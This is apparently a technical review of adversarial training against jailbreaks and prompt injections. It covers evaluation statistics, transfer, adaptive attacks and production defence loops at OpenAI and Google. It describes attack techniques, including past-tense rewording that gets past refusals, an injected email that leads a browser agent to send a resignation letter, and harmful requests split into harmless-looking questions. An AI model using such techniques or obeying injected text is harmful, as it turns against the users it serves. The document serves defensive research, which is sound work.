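Strong attacks are slow, so many tests in this literature use only 40 requests, and each success changes the result by 2.5 percentage points. Even a perfect score leaves considerable doubt. If an attack breaks a share $p$ of all such requests, the chance that it breaks none of $n$ randomly chosen ones is $(1-p)^n$. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

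$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Requests tested | Upper limit after no successes | Change from one success |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% | 2.5 points |
| 100 | 3.0% | 1 point |
| 240 | 1.2% | 0.4 points |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.1 points |

Xhonneux and colleagues describe Phi-3-mini trained with CAPO as 100% robust because GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR all failed on 40 requests. That result is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to 7.2%. The three attacks on 40 requests aren't 120 independent tests, since a request that one attack can't break is probably harder for the others to break too.

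Against MixAT, the five kinds of attack succeeded on 6.7% of requests in the 240-request test but on none in the 40-request version. If the true rate were 6.7%, a random set of 40 requests would contain no successes about 6% of the time. Dékány and colleagues consider the smaller set a good proxy for the larger one, and it did rank CAT and MixAT in the right order, but it was too small to distinguish a low success rate from zero.

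Other results have wide margins of error too. MixAT's at-least-one rate of 15% against all seven attacks is six requests out of 40, which gives a two-sided 95% interval from about 6% to 30%. CAT's 70% gives an interval from about 53% to 83%. MixAT's advantage over CAT is therefore much too large to come from the choice of requests, but smaller differences are often uncertain.

When two models face the same requests, only those that break one model and not the other help to compare them. If the models were equally robust, each such request would be equally likely to favour either one, and the chance that all $k$ of them favour the same model would be $2 \times 0.5^k$. This is 6.3% for five requests and 3.1% for six. Six requests out of 40 is 15 points, so a smaller difference on 40 requests can't be significant at the usual 5% level. The 7.5-point gap between DualAT and MixAT is therefore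 not significant, and neither is WARDEN's 2.5-point improvement against GCG.

These calculations assume a random sample of requests, but Xhonneux and colleagues used the first 40 in HarmBench's test set. The calculations also leave out the randomness of the attacks. When Dékány and colleagues ran five attacks on one CAT model three times, using the same requests, at least one attack succeeded on 70%, 40% and 55% of the requests. An attacker who could repeat the attacks would succeed on at least 70%. MixAT's results varied much less, from 12.5% to 17.5%.

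Training is also random. Three MixAT runs with different random seeds all had an at-least-one rate of 12.5% against PAIR, GCG and the other attacks in that test, but the models answered from 62.8% to 88.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts, depending on the run. A single run could therefore be misleading about over-refusal even when the attack results are stable.

### Transfer to other automated attacks

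The Self-RedTeam attacker sends a single message. Liu and colleagues tested the finished models with two single-turn attacks, PAIR and AutoDAN, and with X-Teaming, which plans a multi-turn attack. GPT-4o writes the plan and Qwen2.5 32B carries it out. The table gives success rates before and after training.

| Model | PAIR | AutoDAN | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 29.7% → 14.8% | 51.8% → 45.2% | 88% → 62% |
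| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.5% → 18.5% | 55.5% → 33.6% | 88% → 80% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 21.8% → 10.8% | 17.0% → 10.5% | 76% → 66% |

Refusals transferred to attacks absent from training, but most multi-turn attacks still worked. On the 14-billion-parameter model, training roughly halved PAIR's success rate, while X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack, still succeeded on two thirds of requests. Averaged over the three models, the relative reduction in success rate was 47% for PAIR, 30% for AutoDAN and 17% for X-Teaming.

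It is less clear that the extra turns are the reason. X-Teaming also uses a stronger attacker model than the training loop does, and GPT-4o judged its results, whereas the HarmBench classifier judged the other two attacks. To isolate the effect of conversation, one could have the same attacker send the same number of messages, either all in one conversation or each in a new one.

The 10-point fall on the largest model may also be partly chance. All six X-Teaming rates are even numbers, which would fit a test on 50 requests. If so, the fall amounts to only five fewer successful attacks out of 50. The 26-point fall on the smallest model is more convincing.

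An ablation of MixAT helps show whether regenerating attacks during training improves transfer to attacks absent from training. Dékány and colleagues compared the normal version, which regenerates attacks, with a static version that used only attacks generated on the original model. Neither version trained on PAIR, TAP, AutoDAN or GCG.

| Model | MixAT version | PAIR | TAP | GCG | At least one | XSTest answered |
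|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | Static | 20% | 5% | 10% | 25% | 73.6% |
| Zephyr 7B | Regenerated | 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 15% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | Static | 30% | 22.5% | 40% | 55% | 56.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | Regenerated | 2.5% | 2.5% | 22.5% | 25% | 40.0% |

This comparison is cleaner than those for Self-RedTeam and MAGIC because both versions start from paraphrases and embedding attacks. On Llama 3, regenerating the attacks protected 12 more of the 40 requests, a substantial gain against mostly unfamiliar attacks. But the regenerated version also answered fewer harmless prompts, so part of the gain may come from refusing more often in general. On Zephyr, the two versions had almost the same rate of over-refusal, but regenerating the attacks protected only four more requests.

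MixAT also protected against two further attacks. The success rate of BEAST, a suffix attack, fell from 87.5% to zero on Zephyr and from 12.5% to zero on Llama 3. An attack that fills the prompt with examples of compliance succeeded against Llama 3 94% of the time before MixAT training and 8% after. Training with CAT instead reduced that rate to zero.

### Rewording and the choice of judge

Simply rewording harmful requests as questions about the past got past R2D2's refusals, even though the model had trained on attacks regenerated throughout the run. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword 100 requests this way, made 20 attempts for each, and counted the attack as successful if any attempt worked. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the success rates are of historical interest, but the study is a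 useful test of what R2D2 had learned.

| Model and wording | GPT-4 as judge | Llama 3 70B as judge | Rule-based judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2, direct request | 23% | 21% | 34% |
| R2D2, past tense | 98% | 56% | 79% |
| R2D2, future tense | 94% | 65% | 87% |
| GPT-4o, direct request | 1% | 1% | 13% |
| GPT-4o, past tense | 88% | 65% | 73% |

Rewording requests in the past tense made R2D2 much easier to break, according to all three judges. The future tense worked about as well. R2D2's training attacks left the wording of the request unchanged, so they did little to teach it that a reworded request was equally harmful.

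Some of the increase could come from having 20 attempts. For GPT-4o, however, a single past-tense attempt already succeeded on 57% of requests. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, 20 attempts would succeed on nearly all requests, rather than the observed 88%. The model therefore seems to refuse some requests however often an attacker rewords them in the past tense.

The judges disagree by 42 points about R2D2 in the past tense. Repeated attempts can magnify a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly labels 2% of harmless replies as harmful, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one such error in 20 replies is

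$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 33\%$$

so a perfectly safe model would appear to give way on a third of requests. A judge that misses harmful replies causes the opposite error. The disagreement alone doesn't reveal which judge is closer to the truth.

Human checks need not take much time. For each request the judge counts as broken, one person can read a reply it labelled harmful, and move on to any others with that label only if the first is harmless. People should also read a random sample of the replies labelled harmless, to estimate how many harmful ones the judge missed. If two people label the same replies, their disagreements would show how often the human labels are uncertain.

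Training a model to refuse past-tense rewordings of requests closes the gap but has a drawback. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests and tested it on 50 others. They varied the share of refusals in the training mix by adding ordinary conversations.

| Share of refusals in training | Past-tense success, GPT-4 as judge | Borderline harmless requests refused |
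|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

After training on past-tense examples, the model could refuse new harmful requests written in the past tense. An adversarial training loop could therefore have fixed this weakness if its attacker had found the rewording.

### New requests, harm categories and languages

CAT and MixAT train on harmful requests from HarmBench's training set or something similar. HarmBench's test requests are therefore new to the models but not very different from what they trained on. To test whether the results hold elsewhere, Dékány and colleagues ran plain requests, paraphrases, TAP and PAIR on 40 harmful requests from XSTest. The table gives the share of these requests on which at least one attack worked.

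| Zephyr 7B version | HarmBench requests | XSTest's harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 100% | 95% |
| R2D2 | 70% | 95% |
| CAT, published model | 70% | 35% |
| CAT, reproduction | 67.5% | 50% |
| MixAT | 0% | 0% |

On the XSTest requests, R2D2 was no more robust than the model without adversarial training, while CAT and MixAT kept their protection. R2D2 refused all 40 XSTest requests in plain form, and PAIR rarely succeeded against it on HarmBench requests, but PAIR succeeded on 87.5% of the XSTest requests. Changing only the attack or only the requests would have missed this weakness, so developers should test unfamiliar attacks and unfamiliar requests together as well as separately.

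XSTest's requests come from a different source than the training data, but they may cover many of the same kinds of harm. Testing transfer to a new harm category would require removing all examples of one category, such as fraud, from training and then attacking the model with requests about fraud. The main published tests of CAT, MixAT and Self-RedTeam do not do this, so they do not show whether a model learns a general idea of harm or only the kinds in its training data.

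Breaking down ordinary test results by category shows which topics are easier to attack, but not what happens when a topic is missing from training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that past-tense questions worked almost every time on most models for hacking, fraud and economic harm, but less often for harassment, disinformation and sexual content. They suggest that requests in the second group contain more obvious warning words. R2D2's results could vary little between categories, since the past-tense attack failed on at most two of the 100 requests, according to GPT-4.

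Evidence on languages is also indirect. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite studies in which safety training in English carried over to other languages, possibly because models represent the same idea similarly in each language. They also cite work in which requests in rarely used languages got past refusals. Neither finding concerns continuous adversarial training, and the main results for CAT, MixAT and Self-RedTeam are not broken down by language. The attacker in MAGIC learned to translate some requests into French, which suggests that translation sometimes helped it during training.

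A language test needs a baseline in each language from the model before adversarial training. A model that writes poor Swahili, for example, may fail to give a useful harmful answer even when it doesn't refuse. The judge may also be less accurate in that language, so fluent speakers should check its labels.

### Adaptive attacks on published defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, choosing and tuning an attack for each one. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, and none withstood them. The researchers checked all successful attacks by hand because a judge model can be fooled.

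Three of these defences trained a language model on attacks:

- Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, gave way on every HarmBench request.
- StruQ, a defence against prompt injection, failed in every case tested.
- MetaSecAlign, which also targets prompt injection, had a success rate of 2% under ready-made attacks and 96% under an adaptive one.

A fourth defence, Data Sentinel, is a separate detector for prompt injections. Its developers tuned it with a minimax objective, so its training loop is the closest of the 12 defences' to continuous adversarial training. The adaptive attack still bypassed it every time.

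The 12 defences do not include R2D2, CAT, MixAT or Self-RedTeam, so the study does not directly test continuous adversarial training. Nasr and colleagues distinguish continuous adversarial training from training on attacks computed in advance. They argue, mainly from evidence on image classifiers, that training has produced meaningful robustness only when it optimises attacks inside the training loop, and only against the kinds of attack used there.

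The closest evidence for a chat model trained in a loop comes from the experiment by Wang, Qin and colleagues, in which an adaptive attack still succeeded on 38% of requests after two rounds.

Automated attacks may understate how vulnerable a model is. Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, an automated attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants together broke every scenario. This compares a crowd with one method, so it doesn't show that a typical person would do better than the automated attack. But a popular model also faces a crowd, so the final test should include human attackers if the developer can afford it.

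### The value of making attacks more expensive

A defence can be useful even if a determined attacker eventually gets through. Many users who want a harmful answer will give up after a few refusals, and a company that runs the model on its own servers can detect and block accounts that make repeated attempts.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and each failed attempt leads to a block with probability $d$. The chance that the attacker succeeds before being blocked is

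$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,d}$$

With $d = 5\%$, cutting $p$ from 20% to 2% lowers this chance from about 83% to 29%. Without blocking, the attacker would need an average of 50 attempts instead of 5. Training and monitoring therefore work better together, and a test that gives the attacker unlimited attempts does not measure this benefit.

Nasr and colleagues want to know whether a defence works, so they assume an attacker with plenty of computing power and deliberately ignore how expensive the attack is. They argue that a defence which a cluster of GPUs can break in 24 hours is not secure in the way that good encryption is. They do accept that detectors can usefully stop unsophisticated attacks, so a defence can reduce everyday misuse even if it fails to protect against someone with time and money.

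The extra effort matters more if every attacker has to repeat it. If one person finds a jailbreak that works on many requests and publishes it, everyone else can copy it with almost no effort. The past-tense rewording needed no search. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download, attackers can also search on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor or block them.

Reporting success rates at several budgets, such as 1, 10 and 100 attempts per request, would show how many attempts an attack needs. Two models might both comply with 60% of requests after 100 attempts, but if one does so on the first attempt and the other only near the end, monitoring is much more likely to protect the second.

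## Repeating the loop on a deployed model

People keep looking for jailbreaks after a model's release, so its developer may want to repeat the training loop whenever new ones appear. Each run produces a new checkpoint, a saved version of the model that could replace the one in use. Repeated training can make the model forget what earlier rounds taught it, and each new attack keeps working until the next checkpoint is ready.

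### One production round

A careful round has seven steps:

1. Collect attacks that succeed on the current model from automated attackers, human testers and records of real use.
2. Remove near-duplicates and group the remaining attacks by tactic, so that one popular jailbreak doesn't dominate the training data.
3. Check that each attack really drew a harmful answer, and pair it with the reply that the model should have given.
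4. Mix the new attacks with replayed attacks from earlier rounds, harmless requests that look like attacks, and ordinary instructions.
5. Fine-tune a copy of the model on this mix.
6. Test the copy on old attacks, new adaptive attacks, harmless requests and ordinary tasks.
7. Release the copy if it stays within limits set before training. Otherwise, keep the current model and change the mix.

Finding jailbreaks in records of real use is difficult because most conversations are harmless. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) describes an automatic method that starts from conversations in which the model gave a harmful reply. A language model separates the wording of the suspected jailbreak from the harmful request inside it. The method then puts ten other harmful requests into the same wording and sends them to a small test model. If the replies contain at least five different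 kinds of harm, the wording is probably a jailbreak that works on many requests.

This method missed 4.1% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, it would flag about ten harmless prompts for every jailbreak it caught. People therefore need to check the flagged prompts before the model is trained on them, or it will learn to refuse harmless requests.

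### The ChatGPT Atlas loop

OpenAI described a loop of this kind in December 2025 for the agent in its Atlas browser. The attacker is a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to write prompt injections. Before it settles on an attack, it can try out drafts:

1. The attacker writes an injection and sends it to a simulator.
2. The simulator runs the browser agent on a task in which it comes across the injection.
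3. The attacker receives a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
4. It revises the injection and tries again, several times if necessary.

The record is more useful to the attacker than a verdict of success or failure because it can show the step at which the agent began to treat something as suspicious. Some attacks take tens or even hundreds of steps, so a verdict alone would give the attacker very little information. OpenAI's own attacker has an advantage over outsiders because OpenAI doesn't show users the agent's full reasoning.

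In one successful attack, an email in the user's inbox contained instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email while working on this task and sent the letter.

OpenAI prioritises attacks that currently succeed when it trains new versions of the agent. After the attacker found a new class of injections, OpenAI released a newly trained checkpoint to all Atlas users. It also uses the attack records to improve monitoring and the safety instructions in the agent's prompt. It can imitate attacks seen in real use and add them to the loop.

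Prioritising current failures uses training time well, but it could let older attacks drop out of the training data. The post doesn't mention replaying them. It also gives no attack success rates from before or after the update, no number of rounds and no results on ordinary tasks. It therefore shows that a large developer can run the loop on a product, but not how much protection the loop adds. OpenAI considers prompt injection, like online scams, unlikely ever to be fully solved.

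### Gemini's adversarial fine-tuning

Google DeepMind has published success rates for a comparable effort. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes how the researchers prepared training data for Gemini 2.5. They wrote varied conversations in which the model uses tools and has access to invented private data, then inserted thousands of automatically generated injections that worked. To get good replies, they added a warning against revealing private information to the prompt. They used a classifier to keep only the replies in which the model ignored the injection and did what the user asked. The researchers fine-tuned the model on these replies and applied reinforcement learning.

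They then ran three attacks from scratch on the trained model. TAP and Actor-Critic write injections in ordinary language, while Beam Search adds a string of random-looking tokens. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

| Attack | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
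| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The researchers report an average reduction of about 47%, which matches the fall in percentage points from 89.4% to 42.1%. Much of the reduction comes from Beam Search. The average for the two attacks in ordinary language fell only from about 91% to 62%.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training because Gemini 2.5 is also a more capable model. The researchers suspect its greater capability made the reduction smaller, since a model that follows instructions better can also follow injected ones better. They also used the same attack methods in training and testing, so the results don't show how the model handles unfamiliar methods.

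In the calendar scenario, a warning in the prompt protected against TAP far more than training did. TAP succeeded 10.8% of the time on Gemini 2.0 with the warning, 94.6% on Gemini 2.5 without it, and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5 with it. But the warning may suit this simple test unusually well, and it could interfere when a user does want to share private information.

### What carries over to jailbreaks

The methods apply to jailbreaks more readily than the results do. A developer can train an attacker against jailbreak refusals, let it practise in a simulator and concentrate on current failures. Keeping the calendar tool out of training is similar to keeping out a category of harm.

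An agent that encounters a prompt injection should carry on with the user's task, so learning to ignore the injection need not make it less helpful. But a model should refuse a jailbreak, and too much training to refuse can make it refuse harmless requests as well. The Gemini researchers found no noticeable loss of general ability after training against prompt injections, but this is weak evidence that jailbreak training would avoid over-refusal.

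Success is also easier to define for prompt injection. A program can check whether the agent sent private data to the attacker, whereas a judge model has to classify replies to jailbreaks as harmful or harmless. The injection has to cause one specific action, while many different harmful replies would count as a successful jailbreak. Resistance to one kind of attack doesn't imply resistance to the other. A model that refuses every harmful request might still follow an injected instruction to forward an email, because forwarding an email isn't harmful in itself.

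### How forgetting shows itself

Direct evidence on forgetting across rounds of safety training is scarce. Restarting each round from the original model, as Wang and colleagues do, limits forgetting only if the training data keep the attacks from earlier rounds, so the data and the cost of training grow over time. Their two trained models scored as follows on ordinary tasks:

| Test | Original model | After round 1 | After round 2 |
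|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 tests | 56.2% | 56.1% | 56.3% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 75.4% | 69.5% | 68.5% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 60.1% | 54.0% | 54.1% |
| MBPP (programming) | 57.2% | 51.2% | 50.6% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 28.7% | 38.4% | 42.7% |

The average hardly changed because gains elsewhere, such as on HumanEval, offset losses in mathematics and instruction following. A developer should therefore set a separate limit for each test. Most of the losses came in the first round, perhaps because the second round didn't build on the first. Wang and colleagues included XSTest in the training data to prevent over-refusal, so they would need another benchmark to measure it.

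Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, studied a related problem, the loss of refusals when developers fine-tune a model on ordinary tasks. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on programming, German summaries and science questions, one after another. Each task had 5,000 examples, to which they added 500 replayed ones. Of these, 350 were harmful requests with refusals and 150 were harmless prompts in the style of jailbreaks, with helpful answers. The training loss was

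$$L = \mathrm{CE}(f_\theta(X), Y) + \beta\,\mathrm{CE}(f_\theta(X_r), Y_r) + \alpha\,\mathrm{MSE}(f_\theta(X_r), Z_r)$$

where CE is the ordinary fine-tuning loss and $X$ and $Y$ are the examples for the new task. The term with $\beta$ trains the model on written answers $Y_r$ to the replayed prompts $X_r$. The term with $\alpha$ instead keeps the model's scores for possible next tokens close to $Z_r$, the scores that the original model gave. The table shows averages over three orders of the tasks.

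| Training | Mistral: harmful requests answered | Mistral: harmless requests refused | Llama: harmful requests answered | Llama: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Tasks without replay | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Replay with written answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Replay with original scores | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
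| Both kinds of replay | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

The harmless requests, taken from OR-Bench, sound harmful. Without replay, both models answered more of them, but they also answered more harmful requests. A developer who measured only over-refusal would mistake forgetting for an improvement.

Training on written answers made Mistral refuse two thirds of the harmless requests. The choice of examples may have contributed. All the replayed harmful requests were plain and all the harmless ones looked like jailbreaks, so the model could have learned to refuse any plain request that sounds dangerous. Matching the original scores caused far less over-refusal but kept most of Mistral's harmful answers. For a safety loop, this suggests matching the last released checkpoint's scores on attacks it already resists, and training on written refusals for the rest.

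The balance of harmful and harmless examples in the replay also matters. With equal numbers of each, Mistral refused 11 to 15 percentage points fewer harmless requests and answered 1 to 6 points more harmful ones. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested this with only two orders of the tasks. Scores on the three tasks were similar with and without replay, so they did not reveal the over-refusal.

The order of training also affected how much the models forgot. After training on science questions, Llama answered 10.4% of harmful requests when that stage came first and an average of 47.7% when it came last. A developer should therefore repeat the safety tests after every update, even one unrelated to safety.

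Measuring the refusal direction inside the model can't replace these tests. On Mistral, replay with written answers changed this direction much more than replay with original scores did, yet resulted in far fewer harmful answers.

These experiments used plain harmful requests, not jailbreaks. They show that refusals can fade and that replay can preserve them, but refusals learned from one round of jailbreaks might fade faster or slower during the next round.

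### Rapid response with a separate filter

A developer can also respond to new attacks without retraining the model. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed updating a filter that reads each prompt before the model does. They tested this on six types of jailbreak, including ciphers and multi-turn conversations:

1. Observe one successful attack of each type.
2. Have a language model write up to 1,000 variants that use the same approach for other harmful requests.
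3. Fine-tune the filter on these variants and on harmless prompts.

The attack success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 on new attacks of the same types, and by a factor of more than 15 on altered versions, such as those using Morse code in place of another code. The average success rate over both tests was 12% without variants and about 1.3% with all 1,000 attempts at writing them. The filter became only slightly more likely to block harmless prompts.

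The models in these tests, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, are now outdated, and the altered attacks still belonged to types that the filter had seen. The study therefore shows that a filter can generalise from one example to close variants, but not that it can generalise to an entirely new type of attack. Unlike methods that use an automated attacker, this one also cannot respond to a new attack until someone has used it.

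Later work also updates something outside the model. Piet and colleagues retrain a detector at regular intervals. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) turns observed jailbreaks into written rules in an external memory, which guide the model's replies without changing its weights. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives speed as a reason to use automated monitors alongside safety training.

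Updating a filter can't make the model itself forget anything, and a developer can easily reverse the update. But attackers can look for weaknesses in the filter too. The UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks, which work on many requests, against OpenAI's monitoring systems, and OpenAI used these jailbreaks to improve and test the systems. A filter also offers little protection for an open-weight model, since anyone who runs the model can remove the filter.

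### How often to run a round

Suppose rounds start every $T$ days, each takes $D$ days to train, test and release, and new jailbreaks appear at random times. On average, a new jailbreak then keeps working for

$$\frac{T}{2} + D$$

days, assuming that the next round fixes it. If a round takes ten days, monthly rounds leave a jailbreak working for 25 days on average, while a round every ten days reduces this to 15. The cost triples, and the model has three times as many opportunities to forget something. A filter that takes one day to update and gets weekly updates would block the jailbreak after 4.5 days on average.

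Piet and colleagues measured how quickly a fixed detector becomes outdated, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from 2023. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. They then retrained detectors at different intervals, using the detector's own labels for new prompts. When the detector started with a month of human-labelled data, weekly and monthly retraining worked equally well. In the last month, both caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, while the fixed detector caught 94.5%.

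The retraining interval mattered more when the detector started with only one week of human-labelled data. It caught 97.3% of jailbreaks with weekly retraining, 95.6% with monthly retraining, and 95.5% with retraining every two months, the same as with no retraining. When people labelled the new prompts, the detector caught at least 99.6% at all three intervals, so accurate labels were more important than frequent retraining.

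These results come from reusable jailbreaks that people wrote in 2023, and Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers didn't adapt to the detector. Automated attackers may change tactics faster. A sensible schedule would combine regular rounds with extra ones after someone discovers a serious new type of attack, as happened with Atlas.

### When to stop or change the safeguard

The success rate of the loop's own attacker can be a misleading guide to when to stop, because it can understate the benefit of another round. In the first round of the experiment by Wang and colleagues, training cut this rate from 73% to 4%. In the second round, the attacker improved its success rate to 9%, and training then cut it to 7%, a difference of only two of the 100 test requests. But the same round of training cut the success rate of an outside adaptive attack by more than half.

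A low success rate can also mean that the attacker has become weaker. To check this, a developer can test the attacker on another model that stays fixed. Wang and colleagues did this with a model trained by latent adversarial training, and the attacker's success rate on it rose from 39% to 57% and then to 60%. The attacker was improving, so its low success rate against its own defender was evidence that the defender had improved. They had set the number of rounds at two in advance, so the results don't show when further rounds would stop helping.

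Another signal is how often the attacker finds something new. If $n$ successful attacks include $f_1$ tactics that appear exactly once, the Good–Turing formula estimates the chance that the next successful attack uses an unseen tactic as

$$\frac{f_1}{n}$$

If 12 of 400 successful attacks use a tactic that appears only once, this figure is 3%. A low figure suggests that the attacker has few new tactics left. Another attacker may still find some, so the developer should bring in a different one before stopping.

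Further training makes little sense if each round blocks a few more attacks but makes the model refuse many more harmless requests. If the model becomes vulnerable to old attacks again, that is a reason to change the replay mix or restart from an earlier checkpoint. If neither helps, the developer may do better working on safeguards outside the model.

Some attacks are better handled from the start by safeguards outside the model. In the second round, Wang and colleagues' attacker learned to split a harmful request into a series of technical questions. Many such questions are harmless on their own, so training the model to refuse them would cause over-refusal. A monitor that examines the whole conversation, or several conversations from one account, is more likely to detect the harmful purpose.

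Peng and colleagues point out that rapid response suits cases in which each failure does little damage, because the developer can fix the weakness before much harm builds up. If a single answer could cause great harm, fixing the weakness after the first successful attack is too late. Such cases need strict safeguards before release, and possibly limits on who can use the model.

### What OpenAI disclosed in 2026

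In July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a model that attacks the company's other models as part of their training. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* describes the method as self-play, in which the attacker and the defending models improve together. GPT-Red found successful attacks in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI says it trained GPT-Red with as much computation as some of its largest post-training runs, which follow a model's initial training on text.

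GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI trained with GPT-Red, failed a sixth as often on OpenAI's hardest direct prompt injection test as the company's best production model from four months earlier. A fall from 60% to 10% would give the same ratio as a fall from 0.6% to 0.1%, but the consequences for users would be very different. The two models may also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red.

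OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It attributes the increase to new training techniques, whereas its earlier work on GPT-5.6 had strengthened safeguards around the model, including classifiers that read the model's internal activations.

In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI likewise credits "new robustness safety training techniques" and describes repeated internal and external jailbreak testing followed by fixes. These descriptions don't establish that OpenAI generated new jailbreaks against each new checkpoint and trained on them. The refusal rates also don't show how many harmless cybersecurity requests Astra refuses, how many attempts an attacker needs, or whether older jailbreaks work again.
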